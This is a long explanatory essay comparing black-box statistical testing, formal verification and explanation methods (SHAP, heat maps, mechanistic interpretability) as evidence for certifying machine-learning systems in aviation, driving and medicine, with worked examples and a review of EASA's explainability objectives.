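The Swedish screening trial showed that radiologists found more cancers with the program's help, and that result does not depend on knowing how the program scores a mammogram. Supporters of black-box evidence, which comes only from a model's inputs and outputs, think certification should work the same way. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribe aspirin and lithium because patients do better with them, although doctors gave aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is yet sure why lithium steadies people's moods.

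A convincing explanation can even be dangerous. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. In a trial of two of these drugs, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but doctors learned only from the trial that they were also killing patients.

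Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, argue that aviation certifiers who tried to understand every network design would never catch up, because there are so many designs and they change so quickly. They add that approving only models simple enough to interpret would exclude more accurate ones that could make flying safer. They accept that explanations help developers find bugs, but consider them unnecessary for a certificate, which should depend on how well the system performs.

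*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) points out that nobody could fully analyse a jet engine or a chemical reactor on paper, yet engineers made both reliable by measuring a few important quantities and correcting them. In law, *Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) favours testing outputs where explanation is too difficult or costly, partly because poor explanations can lead people to trust wrong answers. It adds that testing must not become an excuse for keeping systems opaque when an explanation is affordable.

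All these arguments assume that someone can measure performance well enough, and several groups have worked out how.

### Estimating how often a runway detector fails

Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. Their example is another network that finds a runway's corners in camera images. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position and rejects implausible results. The team's illustrative hazard analysis allows the network to miss the runway in one approach out of 10,000.

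The developers trained and tuned the network on 27,509 images from 55 real flights and 5,000 synthetic images. A separate team withheld 3,488 images from nine other flights. The developers give each finished network to that team and receive its results, but never see the withheld images. No landing has images in both sets.

The training data included, by design, every runway at the 65 airports that Xwing's cargo airline served. Durand and colleagues call this "healthy" overfitting, because an aircraft that lands only at those airports never has to recognise an unfamiliar runway. But the evidence would not extend to any other airport, and might not cover one of the 65 after its runway was resurfaced.

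Nine flights come nowhere near showing a failure rate of one in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 approaches without a miss. The team therefore estimates the rate in simulation, using a method called Bayesian safety validation:

1. Engineers describe the operational design domain in numbers and state how often each value occurs. In the simplified example, these are the angle of descent, centred on 3 degrees, and the distance to the runway, up to 4 nautical miles.
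2. A simulator produces images for a few combinations, and the network either finds the runway or misses it.
3. The method fits a statistical model that predicts failures at combinations nobody has tried.
4. It uses these predictions to choose the most informative combinations to try next, and repeats the cycle.
5. It multiplies the predicted chance of failure in each condition by how often that condition occurs, and adds up the results.

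The team deliberately stopped early, after 33 cycles, to show what a company can do when a network fails. The estimate at that point was 0.0058, 58 times the limit. The company could switch the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where the team says the detector would meet the limit. The company could also improve the network, provided the certification team describes only the general kind of failure and does not share the failing images. Real flights at the tested combinations would show whether the simulator was accurate.

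The estimate is for a single position drawn at random, but the limit applies to a whole approach, during which the aircraft passes through every distance. If all the failures were in one narrow band of distances, every approach could include a miss even though the network worked at more than 99 per cent of positions. A certifier would have to decide how long a miss must last before it counts against the limit.

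### The TÜV AUSTRIA certificate

The Austrian inspection company TÜV AUSTRIA sells a certificate that relies heavily on statistical testing. Its first list of requirements, published in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021), covered only low-risk uses of supervised learning. The company has since expanded the list with researchers in Linz and Hagenberg, but the certificate still covers only supervised learning. According to TÜV AUSTRIA, auditors review documents, interview staff and inspect the model, then return every year, and the certificate needs renewal after three years.

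*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme's three main elements in detail. Suppose a factory wants a certificate for a camera that spots faulty welds. It first defines the application domain, including the kinds of weld, the lighting and the camera's resolution. This definition also includes a procedure for drawing a random sample, such as picking a shift, then a production line, then a weld, so that anyone can repeat the test. The factory then uses the risks to determine how well the system must perform. Finally, testers follow the procedure to draw fresh welds and check whether the results meet the requirement.

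If the system may miss at most 0.5 per cent of faulty welds, five misses in 1,000 faulty welds would match the limit, but the true rate could still be slightly over 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Five misses in about 2,100 faulty welds would be enough to show, at the same confidence, that the true rate is within the limit. If one weld in 100 is faulty, inspectors would have to examine some 210,000 welds to find that many faulty ones. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) therefore let testers sample critical cases more often than they occur, if the testers mathematically justify how they correct for this.

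Audits under the scheme have found mistakes that would make a good test score worthless. One typical error is to train and test a system only on data from German-speaking countries and then sell it throughout Europe. Another is to imitate difficult operating conditions by applying filters to ordinary images, so the real conditions appear in neither training nor testing. Some developers put frames from the same video in both the training and test data.

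Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification, even carefully chosen ones, because information about any commercially important test will leak into training, if only through what engineers remember. They want testers to draw the test sample after training has finished. They also oppose rules about training data, which they call "at best futile". They argue that developers should be free to use any data that improves the model, and that only tests on the finished model can show whether it is accurate or fair.

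This contradicts EASA's learning assurance, which also sets requirements for training data. Durand and colleagues come close to Nessler's view, because they regard records of the training data as good practice but less critical than records of the network and the withheld test data. If the test sample is independent, the argument is strong for common errors. For rare errors, no practical sample is large enough, and checking the training data may be the only way to find out that a group such as children is missing.

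Auditors in the TÜV AUSTRIA scheme examine the developer's work as well as the model's behaviour, and they expect the developer to use explanation methods to look for faults, so the scheme is not purely black-box. Schweighofer and colleagues state that the scheme is not accredited and does not replace the assessment that the EU's AI Act requires, so the certificate is a private statement of conformity.

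### An official limit and a statistical check

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) object that AI laws require acceptable risk without quantifying it or providing a way to measure it. In their framework, an authority first sets a tolerated failure probability and the range of input disturbances the system must withstand. The developer then uses two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to estimate whether the system complies. Neither tool needs access to the network's weights, so an outside laboratory could retest every new version without seeing a confidential design. The authority would also have to state publicly how much risk it accepts, which the UN rules for automated driving do not require.

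Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, explain how the first tool tests a network around one image:

1. It takes an image that the network classifies correctly and makes about 1,000 copies, changing each pixel at random by up to, say, 4 per cent of the full range.
2. It runs the copies through the network and records the highest score that any wrong label receives for each.
3. It tests whether these scores follow a bell curve, or normal distribution. If they don't, it applies a mathematical transformation and tests again. If they still don't, it stops without a result.
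4. It uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong label would score above a chosen threshold.

In one example, the wrong scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059, and the threshold was 0.6. The chance of failure is

1 − Φ((0.6 − 0.499) ÷ 0.059),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so the network would confidently misclassify about 4 per cent of disturbed copies.

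The bell curve lets RoMA estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear among 1,000 copies, but the scores often do not follow one. In Levy and Katz's tests, only 1,282 of 10,000 small photographs from a standard benchmark produced a bell curve without the transformation. With it, RoMA gave a result in 82 per cent of cases in one experiment and 90 per cent in another. Failures were nearly five times as common for cats as for lorries. Levy and Katz suggest that a certifier could set a different limit for each category, such as a stricter one for stop signs than for parking signs.

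The second tool, presented in *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023), runs RoMA on a sample of images from one category and averages the results. It uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound how far this average is likely to be from the true value. With 100 images of aeroplanes, the tool estimated that the network withstood 99.91 per cent of disturbances, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points.

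### The emergency-braking case

Levy and Perl illustrate the framework with an automatic emergency braking system that recognises pedestrians. They borrow aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per hour of operation, and divide it among three disturbances: glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. The requirement is

*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ ≤ 10⁻⁹,

where each *w* is how often a disturbance occurs and each *p* is the chance of failure when it does. Suppose glare affects 5 per cent of driving, scratches affect 1 per cent and noise is always present. If each disturbance gets a third of the budget, the system may fail about 7 times in a billion under glare, 33 times in a billion with scratches, and once in 3 billion from noise.

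The developer then runs gRoMA on images of pedestrians and obtains the certificate if the upper estimate is within the limit. Levy and Perl call this a proof of concept, but they report no sample size and no measured failure rate. They say that Hoeffding's inequality lets developers calculate the necessary sample in advance. In its standard form, the number of images is

*n* = ln(1/*α*) ÷ (2*t*²),

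where *α* is the accepted chance of being wrong and *t* the margin of error. With their values of 1 per cent and one in a billion, *n* is about 2.3 billion billion. A computer that processed a million images a second would need 73,000 years. Simply counting trials without a failure would take only 4.6 billion, so the inequality is a very inefficient tool for limits this strict. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it is conservative.

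Fitting a bell curve to 1,000 samples cannot establish a one-in-a-billion failure rate. On the curve, an event that rare lies six standard deviations from the average, but the most extreme of 1,000 samples usually lies only a little over three away, and no data confirm the shape of the curve beyond that. If its tail were slightly fatter, which a test on 1,000 samples would often miss, failures six standard deviations out could be about 400 times more common than calculated. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) reports that RoMA was within 1 per cent of exact counts on small networks. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but an error of one percentage point is 10 million times the limit in the braking case.

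When the scores do not fit a bell curve, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of disturbances until they do, and leaving the rest uncertified. They want developers to flag these gaps clearly. The certificate would still cover only the conditions in which the scores fit the curve, which may not be the ones drivers meet.

A more basic problem is that gRoMA starts only from images the network already classifies correctly. A detector that never recognised a child could therefore pass, as long as it kept recognising adults through glare and scratches. A certifier would also need to measure how many pedestrians the detector misses in undisturbed images.

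### Proving properties from the weights

RoMA assumes that disturbances are random, so it cannot measure the risk from an attacker who searches for a change that fools the network. Formal verification can measure this risk because it considers every possible change within a set limit. It requires the network's weights, so the evidence is not black-box, but it does not require a human-readable explanation of the network's outputs.

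The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. A network *N* is locally robust at an input *x*₀, within a distance *ε*, if

for every *x*: ‖*x* − *x*₀‖∞ ≤ *ε* ⇒ argmax *N*(*x*) = argmax *N*(*x*₀).

The left side means that no single number in the input, such as a pixel's brightness, changes by more than *ε*. The right side means that the label with the highest score stays the same.

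A tiny network shows how a proof works. It has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and two neurons:

- *h*₁ = max(0, *a* + *b*)
- *h*₂ = max(0, *a* − *b*)

The network computes the score *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 0.5 and reports a pedestrian if the score is above zero. For *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, the neurons give *h*₁ = 1.0 and *h*₂ = 0.2, so the score is 0.3 and the network reports a pedestrian.

Now let each input change by up to 0.1, so that *a* lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and *b* between 0.3 and 0.5. The simplest method finds the range of each neuron separately. The first gives at least 0.8 and the second at most 0.4, so the score is at least 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. This proves nothing, because the worst case would require *a* to be 0.5 and 0.7 at once. A better method keeps track of the inputs. Since *a* is never less than *b* here, the second neuron always gives *a* − *b*, and the score simplifies to

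(*a* + *b*) − (*a* − *b*) − 0.5 = 2*b* − 0.5.

With *b* at least 0.3, the score is at least 0.1, so the network reports a pedestrian for all of the infinitely many inputs in this range.

If the inputs may change by 0.2, *b* can fall to 0.2 and the score to −0.1. The proof fails, and the method returns a counterexample, such as *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.2. The exact limit is 0.15. At 0.1501, only about one input in 3,000 gives the wrong answer. A test with 1,000 random inputs would miss the problem about 72 per cent of the time, but a verifier would find it.

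At 0.2, the second neuron can be either on or off, so a verifier must consider both cases. Each such neuron can double the number of cases. The early successes of formal verification were on networks for ACAS Xu, the drone version of the aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has only five inputs and 300 neurons, but in principle those neurons allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on-off combinations. Verifiers are practical only because they can rule out most combinations without examining them.

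The tools have since been tested on much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest held in July 2026 with more than 3,600 problems. The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, accounted for 18 problems, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. Including a problem in the contest does not mean that any tool solved it. Still, Levy and Perl's description of formal methods as intractable beyond a few thousand neurons looks out of date.

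A certifier who relies on a proof must also trust the program that produced it. The contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Two researchers created the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Under the contest's earlier rules, the judges could have had to accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules but say borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

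The main limitation is that the proofs establish robustness, which doesn't guarantee correct answers. A network that reported a pedestrian in every image would be perfectly robust but useless. Small changes to pixels also leave out most of what varies on a road, such as a person turning round or stepping into shadow, so Durand and colleagues vary distance and weather instead. A formal proof is most useful when engineers can state the right answer for a whole range of inputs, as they can for parts of a collision-avoidance system.

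### What a passed test can hide

The comparison with drugs supports a narrower conclusion than people who cite it often want. Regulators may not know why a drug works, but they usually know how the body absorbs it and breaks it down, and which doses were toxic to animals. Drug trials also measure what happens to patients. The equivalent for machine learning is a trial like the Swedish one, which few makers of medical AI have run. Even a trial of 3,000 people cannot reliably detect a side effect that affects one in 10,000.

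Black-box tests also cannot show whether a model gets its answers in a way that will keep working. Suppose the factory photographed all its faulty welds on one dark workbench, and the network learned to recognise the bench. The network would pass a test that used images from the same collection. Nessler and colleagues would blame the sampling. Testers who drew random welds from the production line would see the network fail, and the factory would not need to know why.

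That reply works as long as the shortcut fails somewhere in the stated domain. But most faulty welds might come from one old machine that also leaves a harmless scratch. A network that relied on the scratch would do well on any random sample until the factory replaced the machine. No test before then could reveal the problem, though an explanation of the network's outputs might. Defenders can answer that the certificate covered only the old machine, and that yearly audits and monitoring exist to catch such changes, but the factory would still have to realise that replacing the machine mattered.

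Drawing a new sample for every test prevents developers from fitting the model to old test images, but it does not stop them from resubmitting until a version passes by luck. At 95 per cent confidence, a system exactly at the failure limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing. A developer who submits 14 such versions has a better than even chance that at least one will pass. The certifier can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts and making each test harder. Allowing ten attempts while keeping the overall chance of a lucky pass at 5 per cent would require about 77 per cent more trials without a failure in each test.

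## Certifying with explanations of the model

The network that recognised a scratch instead of a faulty weld was hypothetical, but researchers have found real cases in medicine. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

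About 34 per cent of Mount Sinai's training images showed pneumonia, compared with 1 per cent of the NIH's. A second network correctly identified which of the two sources an image came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A program that used only the source, and ranked every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image, would have had an AUROC of 0.861. The researchers also produced heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Some coloured areas were over the metal markers that technicians place beside a patient to show left and right. These markers differ between hospitals.

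Shortcut learning occurs when a network learns an easier way to the right answer than the one its developers intended. It is the main reason to want explanation-based evidence, which is a human-readable account of why a model gives its outputs.

### Why a good test score may not be enough

The Indiana images exposed the problem without any explanation of the model, but some other shortcuts are available at every hospital. In 2020 Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network that detects collapsed lungs. Its AUROC was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, and 0.77 for those who did not. Because hospitals everywhere use chest drains, testing on images from another hospital would probably not have revealed the weakness either. The network did worse on untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis. Testers can report results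 for the two groups separately once they think of drains, and an explanation of the model could lead them to do so.

*Explainable AI* (2026) compares explaining a model to inspecting a building's structure, because explanations show why the model behaves as it does, while accuracy only measures how well it did on past tests.

Accident investigators also need to know why a system failed. After the Malaysia Airlines incident near Perth, they found the software fault, so engineers knew what to correct. If a neural network had caused the incident, investigators could have replayed the recorded inputs and reproduced the error without learning which other situations would trigger it. The authority would then have had little basis for deciding whether to ground the fleet.

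Users need to know a program's reasons when they disagree with it. A doctor who sees only "pneumonia, 80 per cent" has to guess whether to trust the warning, but can ignore it if an explanation shows that it came from a marker beside the patient.

There are three ways to obtain such reasons: use only models that people can read, add explanations after training, or examine the network's internal workings. Policy discussions often confuse the first two. *Explainable AI Policy* urges rule-makers to distinguish between them, especially for high-risk uses.

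### Models simple enough to read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that always matched what the black box computed would be the same model, so the black box would be unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it matches the model 90 per cent of the time, it misdescribes one decision in ten, and users do not know which ones.

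Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. One of her examples is a model that predicts a defendant will be arrested again within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences at any age. These rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used.

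In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that predict which pneumonia patients will die. In their data, asthma appeared to lower the risk, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A program that used this pattern to decide whom to send home could have killed people. The researchers' readable model shows each factor as its own curve, so a doctor could see the mistake and remove it. The model was also slightly more accurate than a random forest, a standard method that is much harder to read.

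A model that people can read directly gives a certifier the best kind of explanation, because the explanation is the product itself. This approach suits the network that estimates fuel use from six sensors, which a developer could perhaps replace with a few curves. It wouldn't work for a pedestrian detector, because nobody can write readable rules for 361,000 pixels. Rudin's group has built image networks that support an answer by showing similar parts of stored pictures, such as a bird's beak. These are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks, but a network still determines what counts as similar.

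Even a readable model may not help people notice its errors. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, people estimated flat prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its outputs but worse at spotting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

### Shapley values

Many explanations of the second kind divide the credit for an output among the inputs. The most popular method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Consider a pneumonia program with two inputs, a shadow on the lung and a hospital marker:

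| Inputs the program has | Estimated chance of pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Shadow only | 30% |
| Marker only | 50% |
| Both | 80% |

The two inputs together raise the estimate by 70 percentage points. If the marker comes first, it adds 40 points and the shadow then adds 30. If the shadow comes first, it adds 20 points and the marker then adds 50. Averaging over both orders gives the marker 45 points and the shadow 25. A reviewer would have good reason to reject this program, even if the patient does have pneumonia.

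For *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every group *S* of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the group, and *v*(*S*) is the output when the program has only those inputs. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

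The difficult part is deciding what it means for a program not to have an input. Suppose another program ignores the lung and outputs 80 per cent if the marker is present and 20 per cent if it isn't. In its data, half the images have both shadow and marker, and half have neither, so its average output is 50 per cent. One version of the method fills in a missing input with the value from an image chosen at random. For an image with both shadow and marker, it correctly gives the marker 30 points and the shadow none. Another version chooses only from images that match the known inputs. Since a shadow always comes with a marker in these data, knowing about the shadow raises the estimate to 80 per cent. This version gives each input 15 points, so a reviewer would wrongly conclude that the program was examining the lung.

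The first version has its own weakness, because it tests the program on combinations that never occur, such as a shadow without a marker. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building programs that discriminated by race on real records but not on the artificial ones that SHAP creates, so the explanations could hide the discrimination. A certifier who accepts Shapley values therefore has to know how the developer calculated them.

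Certifiers may also need evidence of cause and effect. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) drew 19 criteria for explanations from three road-vehicle standards and AMLAS, and concluded that finding hazards, managing data and investigating incidents all require such evidence. For example, an investigator may need to show that glare caused a detection error, which then made the car swerve. Shapley values only rank factors, and better software cannot turn that ranking into a chain of causes. Their conclusion depends on a strict reading of what the standards mean by a cause, and the researchers, who work for NVIDIA, acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less.

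They also tried the methods on 1,996 real driving clips with disturbances such as fog and darkness added. In failures that gave no obvious warning, SHAP ranked the true disturbance among its top five factors only 52.9 per cent of the time. This may be partly because the statistical model that SHAP was explaining accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in how far the planned path changed. A method that draws diagrams of cause and effect produced the required kind of evidence, but it linked only three of the seven disturbances to changes in the path. It missed fog, rain, motion blur and blocked sensors, although a black-box comparison of disturbed clips with clean ones showed that all seven had an effect.

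### Inside the network

Shapley values are based only on the network's inputs and output. In the third approach, mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to identify the calculations inside the network. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the first network's internal activity down into features that are easier to interpret. They then look at which images activate each feature, and strengthen or weaken features to see how the output changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes inspecting current models by hand as impractical, which is why researchers have begun to automate parts of the work.

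Two groups applied this to end-to-end learned driving in 2026, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* applies a similar approach to a runway network. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, studied a single-camera planner. They found four groups of features, matching left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. They could recover the car's intended route from these groups alone in 98.3 per cent of scenes. However, the planner receives the route as an input, so this result mainly confirms that the method can find something the researchers knew was there.

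Their other tests are more useful to a certifier. When they edited camera images only to add a stop sign or change a traffic light, some features responded consistently. Turning up individual features changed the planned braking or steering predictably, which is evidence that those features affect the planner's decisions. When the researchers varied the image, route and recent motion separately, the image, including its combined effects with the other two inputs, accounted for about a third of the variation in the features. A certifier could use such a test to check whether a planner relies too heavily on the car's recent motion. The researchers used recordings, so none of these changes affected a moving car.

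Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, also corrected errors. Without retraining, they identified and suppressed internal features associated with bad decisions in several driving models. This improved the models' scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. A certifier would still have to treat the altered model as a new version, because a feature that causes one error may also prevent another.

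Internal features might also provide some of the testing boundaries that an end-to-end learned system lacks. A regulator could require, for example, that a red-light feature be active in 99.9 per cent of images with a red light. But an active feature would not guarantee that the car stops. If nobody found a feature for overturned lorries, that could mean either that the network cannot recognise them or that the search method missed the feature.

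### Testing the explanations

An explanation is the output of a program, so it also needs testing. Most of the best-known tests date from before 2025 and used older networks, but they exposed problems that still have to be ruled out for newer methods.

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check for heat maps that are meant to explain an image classifier. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed its ability to recognise anything. A map that explains the classifier should then change completely. Some did, but those from guided backpropagation barely changed, because they had mostly been tracing edges in the picture. Such maps look plausible because objects have edges. In 2023 Alexander Binder and colleagues showed that meaningless maps can also do well on the check, so passing it is not enough.

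In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. When they applied the autoencoders to language models with random weights, the features scored about as well on automated measures of interpretability as features from trained models. A feature that seems to make sense is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned something. The driving studies partly avoid this problem because they also changed features and measured the effect on the planned path.

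Other researchers compared heat maps with areas that radiologists had marked. Nishanth Arun and colleagues tested eight methods in 2021, using a score on which 1 is perfect. For collapsed lungs, the heat maps scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a network trained to outline the condition scored 0.404. For pneumonia, they scored between 0.160 and 0.519, while a network trained to locate it scored 0.596. In 2022 Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared seven methods across ten conditions, and all seven did worse than a radiologist. But a mismatch does not always mean that the explanation is bad. If the network is using a metal marker, an accurate heat map will highlight the marker, and the comparison will count this as an error.

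For certification, the most important question is whether explanations reveal problems nobody suspected. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2022 by deliberately training networks to use shortcuts. Several explanation methods could confirm a shortcut when people knew what to look for, but were ineffective when people did not. Zech's heat maps are useful evidence partly because the researchers already suspected that the network was recognising hospitals.

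### Do explanations help users notice errors?

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 American hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73 per cent of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased program lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the program also showed heat maps, some of which highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, accuracy fell by 9.1 points. The difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

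In a 2024 study of 220 doctors, Drew Prinster and colleagues compared two ways of explaining a program's advice on X-rays. Some doctors saw the suspicious area highlighted on the X-ray, and others saw similar images from past cases. When the program was right, 93 per cent of diagnoses were correct with highlighting, compared with 85 per cent with past cases. When the program was wrong, only about a quarter were correct in both groups. Highlighting seems to have made doctors more willing to accept good advice without making them better at rejecting bad advice.

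These studies used written cases, whereas doctors who work with one program for months might learn to recognise its mistakes. But in 2025 Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel still warned of misplaced trust in explained advice, which some researchers call the "XAI halo effect" (XAI stands for explainable AI). Regulators who want to count explanations as a safeguard against wrong advice should ask for a trial in which the advice is sometimes wrong.

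### The argument in medicine

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam warned that current explanation methods offer "false hope" for decisions about individual patients. One of their examples is a heat map that highlights part of a lung on an X-ray of a patient with pneumonia. The highlighted area contains signs of pneumonia, but also the edge of the heart and a blood vessel. The map shows where the network found something important but not what it was. Doctors tend to assume it was the feature they would have looked for, but it could just as well have been a texture produced by the X-ray machine.

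They therefore opposed making explanations a condition for using AI in hospitals and recommended thorough testing instead, including on patients from other hospitals. Their argument is close to London's about aspirin and lithium, but theirs rests on the failings of particular explanation methods, so better methods could weaken it. Ghassemi and her colleagues accepted that explanations can help developers and auditors study a model's behaviour across many cases.

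Rudin replies that doctors should have models they can read. This argument is persuasive for risk scores based on age and blood tests but much less so for models that interpret X-rays. Julia Amann and colleagues replied in 2022 that the value of an explanation depends on the setting, including how well the program has been validated, who uses it and what part it plays in the decision. A nurse in a busy emergency department may only need to know how urgent a warning is, while a specialist choosing between treatments may need to know which findings led to the recommendation.

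The strongest objection is that tests at other hospitals would probably not have exposed the chest-drain shortcut. But this supports giving explanations to developers and auditors, for whom Ghassemi and her colleagues had already made an exception, and does not show that a doctor should rely on a heat map for an individual patient.

### What experts in certification expect

For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), Fresz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed 15 experts in AI certification, explanation methods or both between January and March 2024. All were from Germany, Austria or Switzerland or lived there.

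The experts had found explanations useful in development for finding errors and bias, checking whether a model's behaviour was plausible, understanding their data, and helping AI specialists talk to experts in other fields. Many used SHAP because it is free and easy to run, although they doubted its reliability. Projects had failed because the intended users did not understand the explanations or had no time for them, or because nobody could tell whether a pattern was real. Some methods gave different results when repeated, and different methods could give different explanations for the same decision.

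The experts disagreed about how much explanations could contribute to certification. Some expected little, because performance limits already serve the purpose, or because an explanation of a complex model is either too complicated to use or too simple to be right. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, wanted to include them as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. They reasoned that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so a method that finds defects should count even if nobody can measure how good it is. Almost all the experts thought explainability could not be measured, or at least not without user studies.

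Two of them raised a problem for certifiers, who normally check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets a standard and assume that the evidence is correct. A manufacturer may submit a false heat map in good faith. Either the manufacturer has to guarantee that explanations are correct, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible with current methods, or certifiers have to learn enough about the methods to check for themselves.

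The sample was small and came from the researchers' own contacts, so the study is better evidence of what the problems are than of how common they are. The 2025 version of *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* still predicts that explanations will have a limited effect on certification. In *AI Certification*, a later summary, Fresz, Brajovic and Huber conclude that certification will rest mainly on the development process, and that explanations cannot fully answer the question "Is this AI model safe to use?"

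### What EASA asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats explainability as a key property of any safety-related AI system. The second issue of its concept paper sets 19 explainability objectives. Nine cover explanations for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, and ten cover explanations for people who use the system in operation, such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

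For the first group, the developer identifies who needs explanations, why, and which methods will provide them. The explanations should at least clarify how inputs lead to outputs, and help to find remaining bias and show that the model has no unintended behaviour. For the runway detector, engineers might use heat maps to check whether the network relies on approach lights. EASA expects learning assurance to come first, but acknowledges that learning assurance alone may not make a neural network transparent enough.

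The other six objectives for this group can be met without explaining the network's reasoning. The system must indicate how confident it is in its outputs. It must also monitor whether its inputs are within the operational design domain, whether its outputs are within their performance limits, and whether its confidence is high enough. The monitoring results must be recorded, along with enough other data to reconstruct the system's behaviour and its interactions with the user after an accident. Investigators might still not know why the system behaved as it did.

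What users need depends on how much the system does:

| Role of the system | Example | Explanation for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the user perceive | Points out nearby aircraft | Nothing beyond existing cockpit rules |
| Proposes a decision | Suggests where to divert | Enough to judge the suggestion |
| Acts under the user's oversight | Prepares the aircraft for landing | Enough to work with the system |
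| Acts alone, but the user can override it | Flies several drones for one operator | Enough to decide when to override |
| Acts without a user | Fully autonomous flight | None |

EASA's second issue did not yet include guidance for the last two rows. For the systems it covers, explanations must be clear, relevant to the task and available at the right time. A system that suggests an airport for a diversion might explain that it gave weight to weather and fuel, and let the pilot ask for more detail. In an emergency, a long explanation could be worse than none, so the system might give it afterwards. A system should tell the crew before it lowers the landing gear, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft flies. EASA also wants training to cover what users should do when the system leaves its design domain or its confidence drops.

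EASA expects some explanations to reduce trust, such as those that warn of a malfunction. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA added that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context.

One of the objectives for users requires the developer to ensure that each explanation is valid, but EASA suggests no method for showing this. It lists heat maps among its examples of suitable methods for engineers but does not say which kinds pass the sanity checks. ISO/IEC (2025) have since published TS 6254, a technical specification that covers ways of evaluating explanations. Until EASA says what evidence it will accept, a developer could at least repeat the weight-randomisation test on its own network, plant a known shortcut to see whether the explanation method finds it, and test whether pilots reject wrong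 advice more often when they see the explanation.
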